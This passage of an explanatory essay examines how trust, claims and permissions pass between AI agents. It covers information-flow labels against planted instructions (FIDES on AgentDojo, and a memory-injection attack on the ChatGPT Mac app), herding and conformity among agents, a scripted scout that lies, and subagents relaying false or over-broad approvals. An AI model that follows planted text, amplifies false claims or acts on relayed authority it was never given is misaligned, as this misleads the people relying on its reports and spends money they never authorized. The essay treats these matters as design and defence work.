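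This doesn't mean agents should stop giving reasons, since a bare verdict might also convey little of what an honest agent has learned, though the experiment didn't test this. Hsu and colleagues recommend marking which parts of a handoff have a source, as the rewritten coating summary does, and letting each receiver weigh the evidence separately from the sender's opinion.

An auditor looking for borrowed claims in the transcripts would have missed nearly all of the manipulation. Another model compared the first models' reasons with the ten comments, and counted a claim as repeated only if it could quote the passage that repeated it. Only 4.9 percent of the reasons repeated a claim from the comments, but the verdicts that came with the rest still shifted by 0.147. In 28 of the 32 cases the reasons became more negative in tone, but they didn't become detectably longer or more certain. *From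 Agent Traces to Trust* similarly concludes from research on defending agents that unsafe behaviour can come from influence and not only from content.

A developer can detect this kind of influence by running the first model again without the comments and comparing the verdicts, as Hsu and colleagues did. But the developer has to know which input to leave out.

The study covers chains of three links, one political topic and one language. The comments were fixed in advance, so nobody tried to write ones that would survive the later models' corrections. A developer therefore can't assume that other chains would reduce the shift by the same 54 percent. The first handoff removed 39 percent of the shift and the second removed 26 percent of what was left. Two handoffs are too few to show whether a longer chain would remove the rest.

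### Trusting an output no more than its least trusted input

An alternative rule from computer security is to trust an output no more than the least trusted thing that went into it. Nobody then has to estimate how much influence got through. Suppose the subagent reads nine journal papers and one anonymous forum post. Averaging would make its notes 90 percent trusted, but this rule makes them untrusted because the post could have affected any line. That worry is reasonable when ten comments can shift a verdict that also rests on thousands of official posts.

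The rule goes back to Kenneth Biba's work on military computers in the 1970s. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents that work across many requests, cites Biba for the principle that data with low *integrity* (trustworthiness) should not influence actions that need better inputs. In the strict version of Biba's model, a program can't read anything less trusted than itself. In the *low-water mark* version, it can read anything, but its own level falls to that of the least trusted thing it has read, and it can then change only things at or below that level. A third version blocks nothing and only records the lowest level. That may suit a chain of reports best, since the engineer can check the record and decide for herself.

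*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models in a system called FIDES. In the simplest version, each piece of data is labeled T for trusted or U for untrusted, and combined data is labeled T only if every input is T. A more informative label lists everyone who could have written any of the inputs, and combining two pieces of data merges their lists. If the coating answer drew on the forum post, its list would include everyone with a forum account, and the engineer could see that the manufacturer might be among them.

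A label only sets an upper limit on trust, because a model can misread a trusted paper. An untrusted post can still be true. Labels also stay the same as a message passes from model to model. In the recall experiment, the third model's verdict would be labeled as untrusted as the first's. That is cautious, since less than half of the shift remained by then, but the third verdict was still affected.

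The label has to stay with the data in storage too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack on the ChatGPT app for Mac in which text from an untrusted page entered the app's long-term memory and affected later conversations. The memory was presumably meant to hold the user's own preferences, so the planted text gained trust by being stored there.

### How labels spread

If 5 percent of documents are untrusted and a subagent reads 20 at random, its notes have a 64 percent chance of being untrusted. For an orchestrator that relies on three such subagents, the chance is 95 percent. Everything the orchestrator writes later in the same conversation is then untrusted, even when it is about a different coating.

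*Trident* (2026) explains why this *label creep* is worse for agents than for ordinary programs. When a program makes a choice based on untrusted data, the part of the program that depends on that choice eventually ends. An agent plans again after each thing it reads, so the effect of the untrusted data never ends. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that developers have no reliable way to tell which inputs a model used, so they must assume it used them all.

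Costa and colleagues measured the cost on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. They let the agent take certain consequential actions only if no untrusted data could have influenced the decision. Without this rule, planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o. With it, none succeeded. But the rule also blocked a lot of legitimate work, as these completion rates for tasks without an attack show:

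| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rule | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with the rule | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with the rule | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovers some of the loss by hiding untrusted text from the planning model. For example, the planner can forward an email without reading it and so keep its trusted label. If the task requires reading the email, a separate model that can't take actions reads it and writes a summary, which also stays hidden from the planner. GPT-4o sometimes had trouble working this way, especially on the travel tasks. Using OpenAI's o1 instead raised the travel score from 41 to 68 percent.

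This protects an agent's actions better than a person's beliefs. Costa and colleagues point out that a planted email could still make the separate model write an empty summary. Their rules check the agent's actions and treat its answers to the user as harmless, but the engineer's decision depends on the answer. FIDES could stop a planted page from making the orchestrator order the coating, but it wouldn't stop the page from putting "81 percent" into a summary she reads. The developer would at least have to show her the label with the answer.

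### What can justify raising a label

Sometimes an agent has to use untrusted information. Security researchers call the decision to treat it as trusted for some purpose *endorsement*. One possible justification is that the information is very limited. If the planner asks the separate model a yes-or-no question about an email, the email can influence the plan by only one bit. *Trident* extends this by limiting the total. If the planner receives at most k bits of untrusted information, including signals such as refused requests, a manipulator can choose among at most 2ᵏ courses of action, or eight for three yes-or-no answers. On a benchmark of tasks where the plan has to depend on untrusted content, *Trident* completed 54 to 74 percent of them under attack, depending on the model.

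A budget in bits works much less well for reports. The answer to "Does the coating work in sea water?" is a single bit, and the manufacturer only needs to change that bit to mislead the reader.

A person can also endorse information. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an untrusted email with a to-do list of ten items. Without an endorsement, the agent would need a person's approval for each item, but if the person endorses the email once, the agent can do all ten. They built an agent that chooses between these options and avoids reading untrusted text it doesn't need. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, it completed 59 percent of the AgentDojo tasks without asking anyone, compared with 24 percent for an agent that asked before every consequential action. Fewer requests are safer in one way, because people who get too many start approving them without looking. But a mistaken endorsement does more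 harm than a mistaken approval, since it covers all ten items, and the tests assumed that people would recognize manipulated requests. The engineer could sensibly endorse a list of the plant's own pipe sizes, but not a claim about the coating, which she asked about because she didn't know the answer.

A digital signature is weak grounds for endorsing a message, since it doesn't show that the message is accurate. If the manufacturer signs a page about its coating, the engineer can be sure that the page came from the manufacturer, but the manufacturer is also the company with the most to gain. A signature from the journal is more useful, because it shows that nobody altered the paper after publication. Whether a signed message authorizes an agent to act is a separate question.

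The best justification is to produce the claim again from better inputs. If a program finds the sentence with the 18 percent figure in the journal's own copy of the paper, that claim now comes from the journal and can have the journal's label, though the rest of the summary can't. Costa and colleagues describe a more general method by Siddiqui and colleagues, which identifies the messages that influenced a model's response and generates the response again from only those messages.

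The orchestrator could do something similar for the engineer by starting two fresh conversations, one with the forum post and one without it. The engineer could trust the answer written without the post as much as the papers it came from. If the other answer were more favourable, and remained so when the orchestrator repeated both runs, she would know that the post was causing the difference.

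## Weighing agreement between several agents

The engineer could put her question about the coating through ten chains instead of one. If all ten answered that the coating reduces corrosion, she would feel surer, but how much surer she should be depends on why they agree.

### Hooper's rule for witnesses who agree

Besides the rule for chains, Hooper gave one for several people who report the same thing. A witness who provides five sixths of certainty leaves one sixth missing. A second witness of the same quality supplies five sixths of the missing part, so only 1/36 is still missing and the two together give 35/36. A third brings this to 215/216. If each of n witnesses has credibility a, the rule is

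1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

Agreement can therefore more than make up for the losses along a chain. If the certainty from each of ten separate chains has fallen to one half, and all ten deliver the same story, the story's certainty is 1023/1024. Hooper thought that when several lines of written copies agreed, they could make a story more certain after seventy copyings than a single copy had at the start.

The formula can be read as the probability that at least one of the chains worked. If one worked and they all agree, they are all right. "One half" must therefore be a fidelity, not 50% accuracy on yes-or-no questions, since agreement among ten guessers provides no evidence. The formula also slightly overstates the value of agreement between better agents on such questions, because two wrong answers always match. If two agents are each right five times in six and the odds start even, the probability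 that they are right when they agree is 25/26.

Hooper multiplies the chances of failure, which is correct only if the chains fail independently. Suppose all ten of the engineer's chains start from the same subagent's notes, and this subagent copies figures correctly nine times in ten. Even if all ten chains report 18 percent, she can't be more than 90 percent sure that the paper gives that figure.

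### Ten agents that may all have copied

The recipient usually doesn't know whether the agents are independent. Suppose the engineer starts with even odds that the coating works, and each agent is right 90 percent of the time. Suppose also that the agents are equally likely to have worked separately or to have all repeated one source, which is also right 90 percent of the time.

If the coating works, the probability that both agents say so is 0.81 if they worked separately and 0.9 if one copied the other, which averages 0.855. If it doesn't work, the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.1, which average 0.055. The likelihood ratio for their agreement is therefore 0.855 divided by 0.055, or about 15.5, compared with 9 for one agent alone and 81 for two that were certainly independent. The second agent raises her confidence from 90 to 94 percent, while a certainly independent one would have raised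 it to almost 99.

With ten agents, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 12.5, so she should be less impressed by ten that agree than by two:

| Agents that agree | Likelihood ratio if certainly independent | Likelihood ratio with a 50% chance of copying | Belief that the coating works | Probability that they copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81 | 15.5 | 94.0% | 55% |
| 3 | 729 | 16.1 | 94.2% | 58% |
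| 5 | 59,049 | 14.9 | 93.7% | 63% |
| 10 | 3.5 billion | 12.5 | 92.6% | 74% |

This happens because unanimity is a sign of copying. Ten independent agents that each make a mistake one time in ten would all agree only about 35 percent of the time, whereas ten agents that copy the same answer always agree. As the number of agents grows, the ratio falls towards 9, its value for a single agent.

A dissenter can make the others more convincing by showing that the agents didn't all repeat one source. If nine agents say that the coating works and one says that it doesn't, and all ten worked independently, the ratio is about 43 million in favor of the coating working. But in practice, usually some agents copy and others don't. If the nine copied one another and the tenth worked alone, each side has only one independent opinion and the ratio is 1. So the engineer still has to find out where the nine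 got their answer.

Finding out whether the agents copied their answers is more useful than asking more agents. Reducing the chance of copying from 50 to 5 percent would raise the likelihood ratio for ten agreeing agents from 12.5 to 75. Even a 1 percent chance of copying limits the ratio to about 350, less than half the ratio for three agents that are certainly independent.

### Looking for a common source

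The logs usually show which documents each chain opened. If all ten read the same coating paper, their agreement is good evidence of what the paper reports, but that report still rests on only one trial. *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* studies simulated traders and controls the fraction of retrieved documents they share. A developer can calculate the same fraction from the logs. Separate documents may also repeat one source, as the web pages in LaunderBench did, so it helps to trace their citations.

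A reviewer can mistake several agents' endorsement of one rumour for independent corroboration, even when it could check the source documents. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), five agents read the same feed, and another model judged the matter with access to the feed and all five reports. This review did not reliably keep unsupported conclusions out of the final decision.

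Agents can also agree because they are the same model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started building a game at the same time, 18 of which named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents that make the same choice out of so many possible ones may well misread a table in the same way too. Anthropic expects agents in the wider world to vary more than these did, since they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models.

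A developer can measure this overlap by giving two agents yes-or-no questions with known answers. If each is wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1 percent of the questions. If they are instead both wrong on 6 percent, they are both right on 86 percent, and the likelihood ratio of their agreement falls from 81 to about 14. Choosing models from different companies may help, but the developer should still run the test, because models trained on much the same text can have the same blind spots. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) concludes that agreement reached purely through persuasion "adds confidence without adding evidence", and favors checks outside the group, such as running a test suite.

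Wording is another clue to whether reports are independent, and shared mistakes are more useful than shared facts. Accurate readers of the coating paper would all write "18 percent", so that figure shows little about whether they copied. If two summaries both give 81, the error very probably came from the same source. Matching phrases are harder to interpret, since copies of a model can produce them without seeing each other's work. Different phrasing doesn't show independence either. In the recall experiment, comments shifted the first model's verdict, but its reasons rarely repeated a claim from them. The United Nations University suggests tagging any output based on earlier AI-generated content, which would make some copying visible if every system in the chain kept the tags.

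An agent that saw the others' answers before giving its own might have copied them, even if it also read the paper. A developer should therefore collect and save each agent's answer before letting the group talk.

### What agents do when they see each other's answers

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured how far early answers influence later ones. It adapted Music Lab, an experiment on people, using 48 newly generated songs. Each agent looked at the titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. For each of 13 models, one population of 1,440 agents could not see each other's recommendations. In eight populations of 720, agents saw a running count of recommendations for every song, and in another eight the most recommended songs also came first in the list.

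Populations running on the same model diverged from the independent population's choices and from one another, whereas their favourites would have been much the same if the counts had made no difference. With counts alone, for 12 of the 13 models, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than its popularity in the independent population did. This was true of all 13 models when the list was also sorted by popularity. A song with 300 recommendations has therefore had far fewer than 300 separate judgements in its favour.

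On average, the models strayed further from independent judgement than people had, about nine times as far when shown only counts and four times as far when shown the ordered list. In 15 of 16 human populations, later choices were closer to independent taste than early ones, but the models showed no consistent recovery of this kind. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level. The comparison with people is rough, because the human participants listened to real songs and chose how many to try. There is also no correct opinion about a song, so the experiment shows that the agents' choices depended on one another, not that they were wrong.

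Groups can agree on an option that their members individually disfavour. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction can strengthen a model's bias, create a new one or reverse a preference. Pairs of agents each chose a word and earned a reward if the words matched, according to NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen. Some populations settled on the word that their members disfavoured. Larger populations were more predictable, but the size at which the outcome became effectively certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand. Agreement is unsurprising when agents are rewarded for matching, but a recipient who sees only the final word could mistake it for the agents' own preference.

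Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four small open models answer questions with right answers, first alone and then after seeing the answers of six simulated peers. When the peers split, with three giving the right answer, the models abandoned 15.6 percent of their own right answers. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9 percent. Unanimous right peers had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7 to 51.5 percent.

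The difference between those two increases exaggerates how much easier it is to mislead a model than to correct it. The split group already favoured the right answer, so making the peers unanimously right was a smaller change than making them unanimously wrong. Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder. The averages also combine models that behaved very differently. Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5 percent of its right answers when its peers were unanimously wrong and corrected 98.2 percent of its wrong ones when they were unanimously right, so it was mostly copying them. Gemma-2-9B rarely changed its answers in either case.

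A developer can test for this habit before building a group. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that measuring how one agent responds to the number of its contacts sharing a post is enough to predict how far the post will spread through a network. For reports, the developer could show an agent the same claim and evidence with no endorsements, then with three, then with ten. If the agent accepts the claim more often as the number rises, later agreement in a group of such agents will partly reflect earlier agreement rather than the evidence. The developer should repeat the test with several kinds of claim, because the response also depends on the content of the post.

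### How a false claim fares in a group

When agents talk for several rounds, the others can repeat a claim that one of them made up, and to that agent the repetition can look like confirmation. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tracked false claims through groups of six agents running on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. The agents answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds, reading some or all of the others' previous answers each time.

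Without interference, the share of claims that were false fell by about 6 percent of its starting level between the first round and the last. It grew by 28 percent when one compromised agent planted false claims at the start, and by 45 percent, the largest increase, when Jamshidi biased the system's fact-checker towards accepting false claims. The increase under attack also depended on how the agents were connected. False claims grew by 18 percent in a ring, where each agent receives messages only from its neighbours, by 37 percent when every agent received messages from every other, and by 45 percent when a few well-connected agents relayed messages to the rest.

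Checking claims against outside evidence helped more than any other single defence, reducing the share of false claims from 11.8 to 8.9 percent. Giving less weight to unreliable agents reduced it to 9.7 percent, and combining both defences with temporarily shutting out the worst agents reduced it to 7.2 percent. The results for the biased checker show the danger of relying on one verifier, since ten agents that all consult it have a common source again, and that source may be wrong.

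The direction of these effects is consistent, but their sizes are uncertain because the paper's figures don't always match. It reports 45 percent growth in the share of false claims with the biased checker, but it also gives that share as 8.9 percent in the first round and 16.4 percent in the fifth, which is growth of 84 percent. Discussion was not harmful overall, since even without defences the groups made slightly fewer false claims than a single agent, which had a rate of 13.1 percent.

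Other studies disagree about whether discussion helps. *Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) studied more than 10,000 groups and found that discussion made them more accurate on mathematics questions, because agents with the right answer had the most influence. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna) found that debate among copies of one model amplified errors, and that on hard benchmarks the group often did worse than one model working alone. One plausible reason for the difference is that an agent can sometimes check another's mathematics. When it can't, it may know only the other agent's answer and how many agents share it.

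### A liar and a lone dissenter

An agent that disagrees with the rest may be lying, or it may be the only one that knows something important. Anthropic tested models in both situations.

In the test with a liar, a listener made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't see. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of that world. One of them lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision, and nobody told the listener that any scout might be unreliable. The listener could still have detected the lies, because the scouts' areas overlapped and a false report would eventually contradict an honest one. Claude Mythos 5 chose the right route about 85 percent of the time however often the scout lied. Anthropic's Sonnet models did worse as the lies became more frequent, falling to about 62 percent.

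In the other test, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four shared favoured the worse option, but additional facts held by individual agents together showed that the other was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted, 400 times for each model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time. Groups running on other models did so only 17 to 36 percent of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

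Most of these groups would have done better by tossing a coin, which would have scored 50 percent, than by discussing the facts. Four agents that vote based on the same few facts count those facts four times. Anthropic compares this to human groups, whose discussions tend to converge on what everyone already knows.

A model can't weigh disagreement correctly just by being more sceptical of other agents. Suppose three agents say yes and one says no. The model should ignore the dissenter if it is lying but follow it if it has the decisive fact, and the votes are the same in both cases. A more sceptical model will resist the liar better but will also dismiss the informed agent, and a more trusting model will make the opposite mistakes. Human institutions avoid this by making trust depend on circumstances. As Anthropic points out, courts discount testimony from people with an interest in the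 case but protect a lone witness.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) gives good evidence that models face this trade-off. Hussain and Nielbo tested 23 open models that answered questions alone and then heard a unanimous group of peers. They measured resistance (how often a model kept a right answer when the peers were wrong) and receptivity (how often it adopted a right answer from peers after getting the question wrong). Wrong peers overturned 22.8 percent of right answers on a broad test of knowledge and 71 percent on short factual questions, where a model either remembers the answer or doesn't.

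Hussain and Nielbo then tried five prompts meant to make models less conformist. Any prompt that clearly improved resistance also reduced receptivity. Reflection, the strongest prompt from earlier research, raised resistance by 7.9 points on the broad test and lowered receptivity by 15.3. Another prompt, which they wrote to favour neither side, showed the same trade-off. They argue that the model has only its own answer and the group's to go on, so a prompt can make it favour one of them without helping it choose correctly.

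The exception was asking the model to work through the question before answering. On subjects where the models could derive the answer, this improved resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On hard science questions and factual recall, it only raised one while lowering the other, as the prompts did. Deriving an answer gives the model a third piece of evidence that didn't come from the group. The models tested had 14 to 70 billion parameters. The largest current models can derive more, but they still can't work out by reasoning what happened in a corrosion trial they haven't read about.

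For claims like that, the listener has to look at what the dissenter says and how it knows. The lying scout contradicted other scouts about things they had also seen, but the agents with private facts weren't contradicting anyone, since the others had no information about those facts. So when agents disagree about something several of them observed, the listener can compare their accounts and record which agent usually disagrees with the rest. When one agent adds something the others had no chance to see, their silence is hardly any evidence against it. A liar could make up that kind of detail too, so the agent should say where it found it.

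Collecting votes before any discussion prevents copying, but it wouldn't have helped the groups of four, because each agent lacked facts that the others held. It would be better for each agent to list its findings, with a source for each, before hearing anyone's opinion, and send the list to the orchestrator. The orchestrator could then use all the lists to make the decision itself, much like the single agent that had all the facts.

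Suppose nine of the engineer's ten chains report 18 percent less corrosion, and the tenth reports the same figure but adds that the trial used fresh water. The nine would easily outvote the tenth on whether the coating works, but a list of findings would show that no other report contradicts the remark about fresh water, and the orchestrator can look for it in the paper.

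## Handling permissions and instructions passed on by another agent

The engineer still doesn't know whether the coating works in sea water, so she decides to buy a small batch to test on the plant's pipes. She tells the orchestrator that it may spend up to $500. The orchestrator hands the job to a purchasing subagent, which picks a supplier. The subagent then writes "The user approved the payment" to a third agent, which can charge the company card.

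The subagent's statement that the engineer approved the payment is a report the paying agent can weigh like any other. When the engineer says "I approve up to $500", she creates a permission, because she has the authority to spend the plant's money. The subagent's report doesn't create one, even if it is sincere, and it is false if she never approved the payment.

The case would be different if she had told the purchasing subagent to spend up to $500 as it saw fit. If the subagent then wrote "approved", that would be a real approval up to her limit. So the paying agent has to know whether the sender is reporting someone else's decision or making one it is entitled to make.

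### Degrees of belief and limits of authority

Suppose users approve half of the payments that a subagent asks them about. The subagent writes "approved" for 99 percent of the payments they approve and, by mistake, for 5 percent of the ones they don't. Out of 1,000 requests, it reports 495 approvals correctly and 25 wrongly, so about 95 percent of its "approved" reports are right.

The engineer would be happy with that for most factual claims, but an agent that pays whenever it is 95 percent sure will make 25 payments that nobody authorized. Each payment is either authorized or not, so the agent can't make up for its doubt by spending only $475 of the $500.

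Nobody is ever certain of an approval, since even a bank clerk with a signed form in hand might be looking at a forgery. The clerk's confidence measures the evidence that a permission exists. If the form is a good forgery, the clerk may be blameless, but the account holder still never agreed to the payment.

The engineer and the paying agent also have to resolve their doubts differently. The engineer can become more confident in the coating by reading another paper or testing some pipe, and the evidence can come from anyone. The paying agent has to trace the permission back to someone who can give it, because ten agents who agree that the engineer approved the payment have no more power to approve it than one does.

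A link in the chain can strengthen a factual report by adding its own evidence, but it can't pass on authority it doesn't have. If the engineer allows $500, the orchestrator can pass on a limit of $400 and keep the rest in reserve, but it can't pass on a limit of $600. After any number of handoffs, the limit is the lowest that any link has set, much as an integrity label falls to the level of the least trusted input. Likewise, the earliest deadline applies, and only suppliers that every link allowed can be used.

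Copying a permission can enlarge it even if the wording stays the same. If an orchestrator that may spend up to $500 passes that permission to three subagents, they can spend $1,500 between them while each stays within its limit. Copying a fact doesn't cause this problem, because agents don't use up a fact by relying on it. To keep the total within $500, the orchestrator has to divide the money among the subagents, or one program has to keep a running total of what they spend.

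### Current rules for relayed approvals

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in training, covers the paying agent's situation. If another agent relays an approval that it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat the message only as a report that someone gave the approval. Authority can't expand as it passes down a chain. Claude should check consequential approvals against other information it has, especially when the action would be harmful or hard to undo, and should be wary of claims of urgency or special authority. It should treat instructions inside a document or a tool's output as information rather than orders.

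OpenAI reaches a similar result by ranking instructions. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, a public description of how its models should behave, puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Tool outputs, the model's own earlier messages and any quoted text rank below these and "have no authority by default", so the model should treat any instruction in them as information. A subagent's reply usually reaches the orchestrator as a tool output, so "The user approved the payment" would have no authority under this ranking.

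A developer or user can give such text all or only part of their own authority. In one of the Spec's examples, a shop's developer tells the model not to offer free shipping, and to use a customer's quoted preferences only to adapt its style. The preferences ask the model to thank the customer for shopping at Acme and to grant any shipping discount the customer requests. The model should thank the customer but refuse free shipping.

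Authorizing a model to follow instructions from a source is risky because the source can change. For example, suppose a user tells the model to follow the security instructions on a company wiki page, but an attacker has added a step that turns off two-factor authentication. Even though the user authorized the model to follow that page, the model should stop and ask, since the user presumably meant the page as the IT department wrote it.

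For longer tasks, the Spec requires the model and the user to agree on a scope that sets what the model may do, how much time or money it may use, and when it must stop and ask. For instance, a model booking a business trip to London proposes a total budget of $4,000 and waits for the user to confirm. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compare this to a consultant working under an agreed scope of work. Only the original user or developer can widen the scope, even if exceeding it seems to be in the user's interest. Any subagents, and their own subagents, must "operate under the same scope" and obey later orders to stop. They therefore can't raise the limit, but a developer still has to make sure that three subagents don't each spend the whole budget.

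Ranking messages by where they come from has a weakness when instructions travel down a chain. The application decides which messages to label as the user's, and a developer may well give that label to an orchestrator's prompt to a subagent. The subagent would then see "the payment is approved" where it expects a human's instructions. If it relied on the label alone, it would give the orchestrator all of the user's authority. Anthropic's rule about relayed approvals handles this better because it depends on whether the sender had the authority to give the approval.

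OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version includes an updated chain of command. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to the old. The broad approach has therefore probably survived, but a developer should check the current wording before relying on a particular rule.

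Neither company's document guarantees what a model will do. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the Spec is partly a target and that its models don't yet fully follow it. To be sure that an agent can't spend more than $500, a developer should set the payment program to reject larger charges.

### Agents that pass on whatever they receive

An agent can help an unauthorized action along without breaking any rule. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the idea of a *zone of indifference* from research on human organizations, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking. For current models, this zone includes roughly everything that doesn't trigger a safety filter or contradict the system's instructions. In a long chain, a small misunderstanding about what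 the user wanted can therefore pass through every agent, each acting as "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor".

Tomašev and Franklin's group also discusses the *authority gradient*, an aviation term for a gap in rank or experience large enough to hinder communication. A junior pilot may notice a problem and not mention it. The group suggests that a subagent may behave similarly, because models tend to flatter and to follow instructions. An agent handling a payment might notice that the total looks high and pay anyway because the orchestrator told it to.

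Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents challenge a request, or ask a person to verify it, when it is technically allowed but ambiguous in context. They want stricter limits on irreversible actions, such as making a financial trade or emailing someone outside the company, than on drafting an email. This seems right, but they are describing a design and don't show how often such an agent would ask unnecessarily. Frequent requests encourage careless approvals. A spending limit reduces these requests because the engineer sets it once and the agents can then make small purchases without asking her.

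### What a signed mandate establishes

If the engineer's approval reaches the paying agent as a signed record, the agent no longer has to rely on the subagent's report of it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes such a record for agents in general. It distinguishes ownership, which ties an agent to the human responsible for it, from delegation, which lets the agent do particular things for a limited time. The human issues a signed credential that names the agent, the permission and the period it covers, and can revoke the permission before the period ends if the agent misbehaves.

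Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed records called mandates. Signing makes them "tamper-evident", so if an agent in the middle changes $500 to $5,000, the next one can detect it. An *open* checkout mandate contains the user's goals and limits before specific goods have been chosen, and a *closed* one covers the finalized purchase. The user can therefore set the conditions and leave, and the agent can later buy something that meets them.

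Open Experiments' *AP2 Integration* includes a sample, in an earlier AP2 format, that authorizes an agent to buy concert tickets close to the stage for under $500. The sample names one permitted seller, requires refundable tickets, gives an expiry date and lets the agent proceed without asking the user to confirm the basket.

A program can check the price, the seller and the date against this mandate, but someone still has to judge what counts as close to the stage. The seller's statement that the tickets are refundable is ordinary testimony, because the signature shows only that the user required refundable tickets. Likewise, the engineer's signature on a mandate for "the coating that reduces corrosion by 18 percent" is no evidence that the coating reduces corrosion by that much.

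A valid mandate also doesn't prove that the right agent is presenting it. According to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, AP2 ties a mandate to the user's signature, or to a key that the user has authorized an agent to use, but it doesn't verify the agent's identity. A separate protocol from Visa does that. A valid signature doesn't rule out the possibility that someone stole the key or misled the engineer into signing.

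Eco adds that the mandates use a format that lets the holder reveal only the parts a given recipient needs. A buyer could use this to hide a $500 limit from a seller, who might otherwise raise the price. But whichever program enforces the limit needs access to it.

### Who takes responsibility for a relayed statement

Signed records make it easier to find out who authorized what. They are also useful in disputes, and PayPal describes AP2's mandates as "dispute-grade evidence" for merchants. A factual report usually has no comparable record, so it is less clear who is responsible if the report is wrong.

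Some philosophers think this is central to testimony. On the *assurance view*, a speaker who tells you something gives you a right to rely on it by taking responsibility for its truth. Richard Moran defends a version of this view in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005). He argues that believing a speaker differs from believing a statement, and that telling someone something gives them a different kind of reason than ordinary evidence does.

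A review of Moran's book *The Exchange of Words* gives an example in which Sang-Hee tells you that a shop closes early tonight. If you had seen the owner pulling down the shutters, you would have had evidence whether or not the owner wanted you to know. Sang-Hee, however, chooses to give you her word, so you can reasonably hold it against her if the shop turns out to be open until ten. Moran thinks that whether her word is a good reason for belief depends on further conditions, such as whether she is sincere and knows what she is talking about.

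The difficulty is that taking responsibility for a claim doesn't make it more likely to be true. A liar can give his word as readily as Sang-Hee does. On a rival account, hearers are entitled to believe speakers because they can see that speakers stake their reputations on what they say, and a person with a good name has something to lose by being wrong.

Neither account gives the paying agent much reason to rely on the purchasing subagent. Whether or not a language model can testify, the subagent can't refund the money, and if it exists only for a single task, it has no reputation to lose.

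The best reply is that whoever deploys the agent is responsible. This fits the distinction between ownership and delegation, since the human owner stays answerable while the agent acts. AP2 appears to follow a similar principle. Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive* quotes an earlier version of the specification, under which a user, merchant or card issuer is liable in a dispute. An AI agent is liable only if it made a decisive choice that was wrong, and even then someone else would have to pay.

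Firms often vouch for statements they haven't reviewed. A railway company answers for what its staff tell passengers, though no manager hears most of it. The company gives a standing assurance about a certain kind of statement. The firm behind the purchasing subagent could similarly promise that its agents will report an approval only when there is a record of one, and its customers could check whether it keeps that promise.

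A firm can also refuse to give any assurance by telling customers in its terms to verify everything its agents write. On Moran's view, it has then given nobody a right to rely on those agents. Their reports may still be good evidence if their record is good, but the engineer has to judge that record herself. When the orchestrator belongs to one company and the paying agent to another, each company may vouch only for its own part, so the engineer should find out beforehand whether anyone is responsible for the message between them.

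Taking responsibility for an action doesn't create permission to do it. A firm that sincerely promised to refund every mistaken payment still wouldn't have the engineer's consent to make a payment.

### A $500 limit that arrives as "approved"

Suppose the engineer's instruction, in full, allowed the orchestrator to spend up to $500 on a test batch, by Friday, if the supplier accepts returns. The orchestrator tells the purchasing subagent that the user has approved buying a test batch. The subagent finds one for $460 and sends the order to the paying agent, marked only "approved". Delivery and tax bring the total to $540.

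Both messages are true as far as they go, and nobody has lied or misread anything. A paying agent that considered only whether the subagent was honest would pay $540. The limit was left out, just as "fresh water" was left out of the summary of the coating paper, but here the omission makes a limited permission look unlimited.

The paying agent should look for the engineer's own words, either in a signed mandate or in a record that the other agents can read but can't edit. It would find that the order is $40 over her limit. It shouldn't split the order into two payments of $270, because her limit covers the whole purchase. She might well accept another $40, but the agent shouldn't assume so. It should tell her the total and ask. If she agrees, her answer is a new approval for $540.

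If the total had been $460, the agent could have paid without asking her, as long as it was not yet Friday night and the supplier accepted returns. The agent would have to rely on the supplier's website to know about returns, so even a clearly authorized payment can depend on someone else's factual claim.

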